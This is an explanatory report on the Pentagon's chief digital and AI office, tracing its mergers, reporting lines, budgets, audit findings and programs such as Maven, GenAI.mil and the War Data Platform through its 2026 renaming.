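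The Defense Digital Service began in November 2015. It hired software engineers and product managers from private companies on two-year contracts to work on specific technical problems across the department. By July 2021 it had started 92 projects, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024). Most ended in a prototype, which the part of the department that had requested help then had to fund and maintain.

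Congress gave the chief data officer the statutory job of providing common data sets that the whole department could use.

Advana, short for "advancing analytics", began in 2019 in the comptroller's office. It was meant to make incompatible databases work together so that the Pentagon could audit its own accounts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. Officials soon found other uses for it, such as logistics and contracting, and by 2023 it had more than 72,000 users (Defense One, 2025).

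Only the JAIC existed mainly for AI. The word "Digital", which the department dropped in November, covered most of what the other three brought.

Some news accounts, including DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, also list Maven as a predecessor. The founding memos don't mention Maven and the inspector general counts only four organizations, so Maven probably came under the office separately.

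### The merger of 2021 and 2022

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, ordered the merger on December 8, 2021, and gave the details in a February 1 memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The new office replaced the JAIC and took over Advana from the comptroller, and the head of the Defense Digital Service got a new supervisor.

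A statute required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks could transfer the data officer's staff but not the reporting line. She told the new office to draft legislation that would change the requirement.

The office also inherited its predecessors' powers to access all of the department's data, make its own purchases within limits, use special hiring rules and ask for waivers from department regulations. Its head reported directly to Hicks.

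In a companion memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks assigned the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to lead AI policy from basic research through early prototypes, and the CDAO to lead adoption from "operational prototyping" onward. In that stage, troops begin trying a tool in realistic conditions.

The office declared itself fully operational on June 1, 2022. By then the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer no longer operated independently, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* that the transfer of staff and resources was to finish that October.

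Hicks had wanted a formal charter by June 2022, but the department did not issue one until November 2024. Four days earlier, the Department of Defense Inspector General had published an evaluation of the office's governance work, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The evaluators found more than 60 directives and other authoritative documents that still assigned duties to the four old organizations. The drafts they reviewed would have canceled or absorbed only six of them.

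Because of the gap, the CDAO's staff and the chief information officer's staff disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

In 2022 the organization changed well before its documents did, but in 2026 the department changed the name and has announced no change to the organization.

### Leaders, staff and money

John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, was the office's first acting head. Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, took over in 2022 and resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb, an expert on defense purchasing, followed in April 2024 and left in January 2025, when the administration changed. Douglas Matty became the permanent head that spring, and Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment the next January.

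Many of the people below them left too. In spring 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported the departures of officials who had led analytics, purchasing and command-and-control work, and of the Defense Digital Service's director "and her team". One anonymous official called the organization "clearly in crisis". A defense official replied that many of the personnel changes were improvements that matched staff to the office's functions. A spokesperson did not disclose how many people had accepted the administration's resignation offers.

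About a year and a half before the renaming, the same article reported that the list of leaders on the office's website was shrinking, so the short list that appeared in November 2026 had a precedent.

There is no good public figure for the size of the office's staff. A February 2025 organization chart shows the office's units but not how many people worked in them (CDAO, 2025). The department as a whole lost about 10.7% of its civilian workforce between December 2024 and January 2026, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures reported by DefenseScoop, but the office could have lost far more or far less. The GAO had also recommended that the department finish defining who belongs to its AI workforce, because even the department will struggle to count those workers until it does.

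The clearest loss was the office's technology directorate. The February 2025 chart still included a chief technology officer, but officials wrote in budget papers for fiscal 2026 that the post "no longer exists or manages resources", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. The directorate had been allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024.

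A CDAO official said that closing the directorate had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. That could be true if most of the people and money moved to those directorates. But the official declined to say where they had gone, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a reshuffle or a large cut.

The budget figures have similar problems. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a commercial summary of the budget books, lists a request of $615.2 million for the office's main research and development line in fiscal 2024 and $371.8 million for the same line in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities Software Pilot Program* lists $402.8 million for a new line that the office mainly runs.

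The 2026 line combines several earlier efforts and isn't comparable with the others, so the figures don't establish a steep cut followed by a small recovery. All three are requests, not money spent, and none covers the whole office. The department also requested $582.6 million in 2026 for a program that pays for shared AI tools, described in HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. Counting that request as the office's money would more than double the 2026 figure, but it is unclear how much of it the office controls.

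### The August 2025 move

Feinberg's memo of August 14, 2025 put the office under the "authority, direction, and control" of Michael, the under secretary, effective immediately. Feinberg gave Michael's staff 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to propose changes to the office's charter and a plan for who should run Advana and Maven, according to DefenseScoop's report on a leaked copy of the memo.

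Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the JAIC, was among the sharpest critics. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025), he argued that when an office loses its direct line to top leaders, the troops conclude that "This isn't a priority", whatever those leaders intended. He also pointed out that Feinberg had not addressed the office's ties to the combatant commands, which run military operations around the world and had helped the office test new tools and put them into use.

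Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, said the move could work if AI was already spreading through the military services so quickly that it no longer needed a powerful central office. But Horowitz thought the Pentagon had been too slow for that.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers might consider the same arrangement for the CDAO. This precedent is probably the critics' best evidence because it involves a similar office in the same position, although the evidence is secondhand.

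The department replied that the move would not add layers of review. Feinberg's main argument was that a single official should oversee AI from research to deployment. That is reasonable given the 2022 division of labor, under which responsibility for a new tool had to pass from the under secretary to the CDAO partway through development. The two officials had no common boss below the deputy secretary. After August 2025, the under secretary was in charge of both parts of the process.

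The disagreement is partly about what was holding AI back. The move should help if the problem was the handover between research and use, but the office's lower rank should make things worse if the problem was military services ignoring a central office. A former official, speaking anonymously, told Breaking Defense that it would be "great" if the move meant AI was becoming routine, but that putting AI under a research organization seemed at odds with deploying it quickly.

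By 2026 the office's leaders were calling the move a success. Andrew Mapes said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI "more prominent" and let the office work faster. The only concrete saving he described, a modest one, was that the office no longer had to maintain its own business unit. Mapes worked under Michael, so he would have found it hard to tell a reporter that the move had failed.

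The loss of rank shows up in routine correspondence. When the inspector general sent the 2024 evaluation to the office, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy replied. In May 2026 an audit of Advana went instead to the under secretary, whose deputy replied on the CDAO's behalf.

### The January 2026 memos and Stanley's appointment

On January 12, 2026, Hegseth announced that Stanley would run the office. The same day, the Pentagon released three memos that confirmed the office's place under Michael and expanded its duties.

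In the first memo, Hegseth set up the group of innovation offices under Michael and replaced three overlapping councils with one that Michael leads. In the speech that day, Hegseth said Michael would report to him "face-to-face every day". If that happened, the office may have lost less access to the secretary by reporting to Michael than it would appear from the organization chart.

The second memo, the AI strategy that Feinberg had asked for, made the CDAO responsible for the seven quick projects that Stanley later described to Congress. Hicks's 2022 memos had mostly assigned the office to work on policy and support other people's projects, so the strategy gave it a larger role in running projects itself.

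The third, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), divided Advana into three programs, including the War Data Platform and one that kept the financial work. According to DefenseScoop, the financial program was to return to the comptroller's office, partly undoing the 2022 merger.

The office had held a legal right to department data since 2022, and the same memo gave it a quick way to enforce that right. Anyone in the department who refused a CDAO data request now had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who could settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

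"Demotion" is accurate for the office's rank, but five months later its leaders gave it more projects and a stronger claim to other people's data, which is some evidence against Shanahan's view that AI had stopped being a priority. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasons for the January reorganization but expected friction, because it blurred the lines between Michael's role and those of the offices below. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, agreed and looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

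### What auditors found

The inspector general's reports show an office that had trouble with basic administration, whatever it was called.

In the 2024 audit of the Defense Digital Service, the auditors found that five of the 10 projects they reviewed had achieved their purpose. The records for the other five were too poor to show whether they had. The auditors also confirmed a complaint that the service's directors had improperly granted themselves waivers to use unauthorized software, which put sensitive information at risk. The CDAO inherited many of these problems, since most of the sampled projects had begun before the merger.

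The CDAO disputed parts of the evaluation published that November, including the suggestion that the lack of an approved implementation plan had hampered its AI strategy. It said its staff were already following written guidance. But it conceded that the inspector general made "a credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

The most detailed findings are in the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), which examined how data from outside the department's financial systems gets into Advana. Of 387 such systems, 78 had no data-sharing agreement with the office. The auditors checked the forms for 29 people whose special access let them change how data moved into Advana, and found that 26 of the forms didn't properly support that access. On 14 forms, the contractor's expiration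 date had already passed, in one case in May 2019.

The office also had no general check that incoming data was accurate and complete. Staff for the three systems the auditors studied closely had built their own checks, but staff for other systems may not have.

CDAO officials blamed high turnover and staff shortages for some of this, which is consistent with the departures of 2025. They also said they hadn't thought the security rules applied to every system, but the auditors replied that the rules allow no exceptions. The inspector general considered 10 of the 12 recommendations unresolved because the under secretary's deputy had rejected or not fully addressed them. For example, the deputy wanted to reduce the number of systems that needed agreements rather than write the 78 missing agreements.

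The auditors tested Advana's controls but not its data, so they showed that nobody could be sure the data was accurate, not that it was wrong. They collected the access forms in April 2025, four months before Feinberg moved the office, so the move can't have caused the weaknesses in those forms. The findings are also poor evidence of whether the move helped.

### The 2025 move and the 2026 renaming compared

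| | August 2025 move | January 2026 memos | November 2026 renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting line | From the deputy secretary to Michael | Confirmed under Michael | No change announced |
| Authority | Michael gained control of the office, which kept its statutory duties | Seven-day rule for refusing data requests | No change announced |
| Money | No transfer reported, but Feinberg asked for cost estimates for Advana and Maven | Advana's finance work to return to the comptroller | No change announced |
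| Staff | No cuts ordered, though the office later gave up its business unit | New head, and separate teams for the parts of Advana | No change announced, though reporters soon asked about vacancies |

The last column is limited evidence because the Pentagon didn't announce the 2025 move at first either. DefenseScoop got the memo from an anonymous source the day after Feinberg signed it, and only then did a defense official acknowledge it. The CDAO (2025) published a statement on August 20. A similar memo from November 2026 could exist without the public knowing, but a secret reorganization on that scale seems unlikely, because the 2025 memo leaked within a day and no similar memo had appeared in news coverage by early December.

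Even a complete set of memos wouldn't show how much influence the office has. Under its charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO reported directly to the secretary. That was the office's highest formal position ever, yet accounts of the 2025 move all describe the CDAO as reporting to the deputy secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit still has a direct reporting line to the secretary by law, but Michael took control of it in August 2025. Its director could try to bypass Michael, but Breaking Defense thought Hegseth and Feinberg were unlikely to be sympathetic.

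How people respond to the office would be better evidence, and the seven-day rule should produce some, because anyone who refuses must now defend the decision to Michael in writing or orally. If Michael usually overrules the military services, the office has real power over their data, whatever it is called. If the refusals usually stand, its legal right to the data gives it much less power. A count of these disputes and their outcomes would be more useful than an organization chart, but the department does not appear to have published one.

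## The programs the office runs and the data on them

The SIO inherited a targeting and command system, a data platform, a chatbot website, several newer AI projects and a marketplace for buying software. The department has released many figures on them, mostly counts of users, prompts and targets struck. Auditors and outside researchers have published far less, and very little of it covers the AI's accuracy.

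### Maven, from a drone camera to a commander's screen

The Maven Smart System puts many kinds of military information on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces.

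Public demonstrations show how one piece of data moves through the system. Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher.

1. The video reaches Maven along with the other feeds. Many sensors use their own data formats, so the software has to reconcile them before it can show everything on the same map.
2. A computer-vision model, which engineers have trained on labeled images, scans the video. It marks the truck with a yellow box on the user's screen.
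3. An analyst checks the label, perhaps by comparing the video with radar from the same spot. The analyst can reject it if the "launcher" turns out to be a load of pipes.
4. If the label holds up, the analyst nominates the truck as a target. The software packages the details of the detection for the next stage, as a Palantir official explained to DefenseScoop.
5. The software suggests aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
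6. An authorized user picks one and orders the strike, then watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

Stanley showed the public a similar sequence in March and said that it used to take eight or nine separate systems. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defense official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that viewers wrongly concluded AI was running the war with Iran.

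Analysts can also use large language models in Maven to ask questions in ordinary English, get help with possible courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports an anonymous official's estimate that these models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but cites no test for either number.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that people always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Rozouvan writes in *Special Report*, an article for the military publisher Janes, that once a person approves a target, Palantir's platform can complete the link from sensor to weapon. Janes learned this from Palantir representatives, so it is evidence of what the software can do, not of how US forces have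 configured it. Cooper's statement would be true whether or not they have configured it this way. It is harder to find out how much time and information the person has before approving.

### Project Maven and the 2026 directive

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main contractor.

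In 2022 the Biden administration split the work on Maven between the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text-based functions, while the NGA produced the computer-vision models. The NGA's share, also called Maven, became a program of record in 2023, so some older documents describe Maven as a program of record years before the Maven Smart System was due to become one.

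Feinberg ended the split with a memo on March 9, 2026. He told officials to move the system's administration and oversight to the CDAO and to make it a program of record by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the military services.

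As a program of record, Maven would be included in the department's five-year spending plan. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the status matters mainly as a signal to the military services, which put off formal training and maintenance for a tool until it has that status. But she thinks Maven spread quickly because it had very little structure, and that making it a formal program could "squash the innovation".

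It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. In August an official said the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The new director was Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose current role the Pentagon won't confirm.

Feinberg also asked Michael to consider a new program office for joint command and control as Maven's "permanent home", an option that has been under consideration since March. Depending on where the department put that office, the SIO could lose its best-known program, which would be a much bigger change than a new name.

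### Maven's budget and contracts

Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Both figures are ceilings and don't measure what the department has spent.

The department pays for most of Maven's licenses and engineering support through its Mission Command Applications program. It planned to spend more than $103 million on the program in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, then asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). It expects to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Officials attributed the increase to Maven's move to a program of record.

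More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to Maven. That is more than the old contract allowed through 2029, which may be one reason Feinberg told officials to move Maven's contracts to the Army's existing enterprise agreement. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Army's agreement with Palantir combined 75 earlier contracts and could be worth $10 billion over 10 years. The switch could make Maven harder to track, because a future order might appear in contract records under the Army's name instead of the SIO's.

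Two other large figures are easy to misread:

- Greenberg Traurig lists $2.3 billion in the 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform. It probably overlaps with the $2 billion request, so the two shouldn't be added.
- In August, Feinberg directed up to $244 million to Palantir through March 2027. The draft memo that Jamison describes didn't identify the programs. Feinberg's stated aim was to find delays in producing and maintaining munitions, so much of the money may have nothing to do with Maven.

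### What the Maven numbers show

Officials and researchers have given these user counts since last year:

| Date | Maven users | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Reported by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, Michael's deputy, speaking in September |
| May 2026 | More than 50,000 | Stanley's testimony to Congress |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol |

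Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Mazol credited the war with Iran for the latest doubling in users. The war probably helped, but Palantir had already claimed that the number of users was doubling every six months. It doubled about every seven months between the first and last rows of the table, so growth during the war was roughly in line with what Palantir had claimed for the years before the war.

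At that pace, Maven would pass 200,000 users around April 2027 with or without the renaming. On October 1, six weeks before the renaming, the Marine Corps also made accounts available to all authorized personnel in the units covered by its Maven plan (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

The user figures don't quite match. Stanley told Congress in May about a "four-fold increase in users", but if Maven had 50,000 users in January, a fourfold wartime increase would have brought it to 200,000. He may have been counting from an earlier date or including only some users. The department hasn't said whether a "user" is someone who works in Maven every day or anyone with an account, and the Marines' new policy could add many accounts that people rarely use.

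Stanley's best-known claim about Maven's use in combat, which he repeated at a conference in September, is that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which it calls ten times what was possible before Maven.

These figures are a good measure of how much US forces bombed but a poor measure of Maven's contribution, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders from above. Any strike on the wrong building would also count toward the total. To judge Maven's military value, someone would need to know how many of these targets analysts would have found without it, how many it misidentified, and what the strikes achieved.

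The claims about speed are hard to compare too. In May Stanley said targeting had gone "from days into seconds", which doesn't match his figure of a drop from weeks to hours for coordinating it in the Middle East. He may have meant different stages of the process, but he didn't say which steps each figure covered.

The most useful outside evidence comes from Army exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. That is an impressive saving in labor, even if some of it came from two decades of other improvements in sensors and networks. But the result comes from an exercise, and it is weak evidence about how often the computer vision was wrong.

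Public accuracy figures are scarce and old. In Project Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm recognized people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Today's models are surely much better, but even a high accuracy rate can be misleading when real targets are rare.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 trucks, 10 carry rocket launchers. A model finds nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless trucks, or about 100. It has classified about 99% of the trucks correctly, yet more than nine in 10 of the trucks it flagged are harmless. The drivers of those harmless trucks would then depend mainly on the analyst's check in step 3 for protection, and counts of users or strikes don't measure how well analysts do that check.

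The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) examined part of the program, but the report is classified. The only result made public is that it led to one recommendation, which is still open.

Feinberg promised in his March memo that program-of-record status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". The department's independent office for operational testing now has less capacity to help with that. GAO (2026) found that the secretary had ordered the office in May 2025 to reduce its workforce and drop any work the law didn't require. GAO also warned that efforts to field weapons faster could outpace the office's oversight, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. That warning was about weapons testing in general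 and doesn't show that Maven has gone untested.

### The War Data Platform

The War Data Platform mainly passes standardized data to people and software elsewhere in the department. In his testimony, Stanley gave the example of two transport systems, GATES, which tracks cargo and passengers on military aircraft, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patients the military is evacuating. A planner who can see both could spot, for instance, a cargo flight with room for wounded soldiers on the way back.

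People outside the Pentagon also use the platform, which runs in a shared workspace where the US, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine.

All of this was part of Advana until Advana was split in January. Mapes told Federal News Network that Advana had acquired many tools and applications that "may not have necessarily truly served enterprise purposes", and the split was meant to fix that.

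On September 3 the department announced that the War Data Platform had received an unmodified "SOC 1 Type 2" opinion, which Newsroom America summarized as a "clean audit opinion". SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that independent accountants write about organizations that handle data or transactions for others. A SOC 1 report covers the controls that could affect customers' financial statements, such as who can change a payment record. For a Type 2 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed and test whether they worked over a period, usually six months to a year. "Unmodified" means that the accountants had no serious reservations.

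The opinion is outside evidence, and better evidence than a user count. But it covers only the controls that the office included, and it doesn't certify that every record is correct, that the system is secure against hackers, or that an AI model trained on the data will give good answers. It is also far short of a clean audit of the whole department, which the Pentagon hopes to get by 2028.

The opinion is consistent with the inspector general's harsh May audit of Advana. Advana drew on 437 systems, according to MeriTalk, and the Department of War Inspector General was concerned with the 387 that weren't financial. A SOC 1 opinion mainly covers the financial side. The office could have had good controls on payment data while lacking agreements for dozens of the systems that supply other data.

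It is odd that the War Data Platform got a financial opinion, since the department had split it off to keep it separate from financial work. Officials were most likely using the new name loosely; Federal News Network also described Advana as "now the War Data Platform". If they were, the accountants may have mainly tested Advana, the older system.

Stanley gave Congress user counts for Maven and GenAI.mil but not for the War Data Platform. A count would be hard to interpret, because someone looking at a map in Maven may be relying on the platform's data without knowing it.

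### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the program that most Pentagon employees are likely to have used. An employee types a question or uploads a document, and a commercial language model writes a summary, a draft or code. The employee decides what to do with the output. Hegseth launched the site in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini and announced the next month that xAI's Grok would join it.

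Service members, civilians and contractors can use the site for Controlled Unclassified Information, according to the CDAO. Such information, which includes personnel records and some technical drawings, isn't secret but still needs protection. The site meets Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security rating for cloud systems that hold this data. A contracting officer could upload a sensitive draft contract, but not a secret war plan. Elsewhere on its old website, the CDAO described the program as covering Level 5 "and above". Level 6 is for secret data, so the office was at least planning versions for classified networks.

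The site reached 1 million users earlier this year and 1.2 million by May, and Michael put the number at 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The June figure is about half of the 3 million people Stanley hopes to reach with AI across the department.

The number of prompts is a better measure of how much people use GenAI.mil than the number of users. When it reached 1 million users, they had entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each since December. Someone who relied on a chatbot every day could enter that many in a week, so many of the million must have been occasional users or had only just joined.

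Employees can also build agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Stanley mentioned agents that search the US Code and agents that answer questions about the law of armed conflict. He told Congress in May that the department had deployed over 60,000 agents, but three weeks earlier another official said people had built 100,000, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Both figures could be right if many people built an agent to try it out but never deployed it.

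These figures don't measure how often the answers are right. A wrong answer about whether a strike is lawful could get people killed, while a clumsy meeting summary wastes a few minutes. By May the department had trained more than 30,000 people to use GenAI.mil, about one in 40 of its users.

### The pace-setting projects and Tradewinds

The January AI strategy includes seven quick projects, which the office calls "pace-setting projects". GenAI.mil is one of them. The table describes the other six, based on the CDAO's website and Stanley's testimony.

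| Project | What it is for | What the office has reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Finding new ways to fight with and against drones and other AI-enabled weapons | Work with Special Operations Command, and drones in trained operators' hands within 90 days |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes | Work with Indo-Pacific Command, with the first targeting agents due within a year |
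| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for trying out tactics and teaming people with machines | Work with DARPA, using data from live exercises |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years" | A launch, but no public results |
| Project Grant | Making deterrence less static, partly by combining military and intelligence data | Indo-Pacific Command as co-leader, but no public results |
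| Enterprise Agents | A guide to building AI agents for office work | A launch, but no public results |

Swarm Forge is a competition in which companies answer a public call for proposals and test their technology with military units. Its 90-day result is the most concrete in the table, but it measures how quickly the drones arrived, not how well they worked. Open Arsenal's goal is realistic only if it includes changes to existing equipment. Engineers might reprogram a radar jammer within hours of learning about a new enemy radar, but they couldn't build a new missile in that time.

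Agent Network could change Maven the most. Mapes told Federal News Network that the aim was to put AI agents inside command systems like Maven. An agent might draft the list of possible strikes in step 5 and decide which detections deserve attention first, which would leave the analyst with fewer choices. The first targeting agents could appear in early 2027. The office had planned them months before anyone proposed its new name, though some people will probably connect the two if the agents appear then.

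Tradewinds is meant to help the Pentagon buy software faster. A company submits a video of up to five minutes explaining how its product would solve a military problem. If government evaluators approve the pitch, the product joins an online marketplace as "awardable". Any Pentagon buyer can then negotiate a contract without holding a new competition, because the evaluation has already met the requirement for one.

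An "awardable" product has not necessarily been tested, because the evaluators judge a short pitch. It can also stay in the marketplace without a single sale. A count of awardable products would therefore show how much companies want to sell to the Pentagon but reveal little about what troops use.

### Commercial suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

The office depends on companies for most of this technology. Palantir supplies Maven, and Google and xAI supply models for GenAI.mil. OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are among the eight companies with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

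It isn't clear who owns Maven. The Marine Corps described it in October as "government-owned, contractor-operated", according to Vincent, but in his March demonstration Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Companies that sell software as a service normally keep ownership and charge for access. The Marines also described the data in Maven as the department's own, so the simplest explanation is that the government owns the data and Palantir owns much of the software. If so, the Pentagon could take its data elsewhere but would have to rebuild the tools. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the military's main command platform could "lock them in for a decade."

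According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified networks, and its Claude models powered Maven's language features before the company's dispute with the Pentagon and during the war with Iran. The dispute, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, began while the two sides were renegotiating a July 2025 contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude and the removal of limits it had previously accepted, and Anthropic refused.

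The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic argues that some uses are too dangerous even if they are legal, and that a company can choose what it sells. The supply-chain risk label forced Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the results were mixed at the time CSIS wrote about the dispute.

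Michael conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work. Palantir says its software can use models from many companies, but CSIS couldn't tell which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

Changing the model could affect analysts much more than renaming the office. Two language models can summarize the same reports differently or suggest different courses of action, so instructions that worked well with Claude would need retesting. The user counts don't reflect a change of model, since someone who worked with Claude in March and another model in October is still counted as one user.

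### Program changes since November 13

No public record so far links the renaming to a change in any program's scope, budget or contract. Vincent's November 24 report mentions no new contract or funding, and Maven was still under the office.

The office's programs had already changed a lot in the months before the renaming. In September Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and now helped with logistics, readiness and budgeting (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). He then told the DefenseTalks conference on September 22, a week before Trump signed the order, that "my job now shifts" from battlefield uses toward supply chains, so that the military could sustain a war of 90 or 180 days.

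Changes in spending will be the hardest to interpret. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, so spending on Maven could rise steeply just after the renaming because of a request the department made in the spring. The fiscal 2028 request, which normally reaches Congress early in the year, will be a better test. If it includes money for a task that wasn't in the 2027 plans, and officials link that task to the SIO's new mission, the renaming will have had some effect on the programs. A Maven request close to the $1.9 billion already planned would not be evidence of such an effect.

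## What reporters observed after the renaming

The office's programs carried on much as before. On November 24, Vincent reported that the office had been gradually changing the design and contents of SI.mil since the renaming, and that basic details about its priorities and structure had disappeared. The leadership page listed only Stanley and Andrew Mapes, the principal deputy. Earlier in the year, the CDAO had named at least seven other officials on the old site.

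The missing priorities may matter more for judging the office's mission than the missing names, which got most of the attention. Anyone with a saved copy of AI.mil from July can compare it with the November press release, but outsiders will have much less to compare if the office drops a priority next spring without announcing it.

Outsiders also lack a current organization chart. The one Vincent's article links to dates from February 2025, before Feinberg put the office under Michael and Hegseth split up Advana. The department posted that chart in its Freedom of Information Act reading room, so someone could request a newer one under the Act. These requests often take months, but a chart dated after November 13 would be better evidence of how the office is organized than anything on the website.

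### Who runs Maven?

Vincent asked the Pentagon who was directing the Maven Smart System. Spokespersons didn't directly answer, and they wouldn't confirm Colonel Molly Solsbury's current role.

One anonymous source, discussing the office's internal workings, said that Solsbury was no longer the director and suggested that several other senior roles were unfilled. Vincent doesn't report a second source for either claim.

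The spokespersons' silence about Solsbury makes the source's account somewhat more likely, because they could easily have confirmed that Solsbury was still the director. But they also declined to describe other high-level positions, so they might have said nothing about Solsbury either way.

Even if the source is right, Vincent's article doesn't give a date or a reason for Solsbury's departure. DefenseScoop reported the colonel's appointment on August 5, so Solsbury held the job for less than four months. The renaming can't have been the cause if Solsbury left in October, and even a departure after November 13 could have had other causes. Maven was supposed to become a program of record by the end of September, and officials had been considering a new program office to run it. Either could have led to a change of director.

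### Why the names might be missing

Three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new site was unfinished | The office was still changing it in late November | The leadership page was already up, and copying seven names takes minutes | The names return without any announcement |
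| People had left | The anonymous source described several empty roles | "Several" isn't all, and an office can list a job while it is vacant | Dated announcements of departures or successors |
| Officials chose to disclose less | Spokespersons wouldn't supply the information either | Press offices often avoid confirming a departure before they can name a successor | The names stay off the site after the office fills the posts |

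The department said in its November 13 announcement, as summarized by Newsroom America, that the transition would reach its digital systems "over the coming weeks", and Vincent looked at the site only 11 days later. But the department also said all of the office's public resources were "now consolidated" at SI.mil, so a company looking for the director of the War Data Platform could reasonably have expected to find the name there.

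An unfinished website also doesn't explain the spokespersons' silence, since they could have answered by email. The best guess is that some people had left and officials didn't want to discuss the leadership until they had replacements, but the department gave Vincent no reason for the removals.

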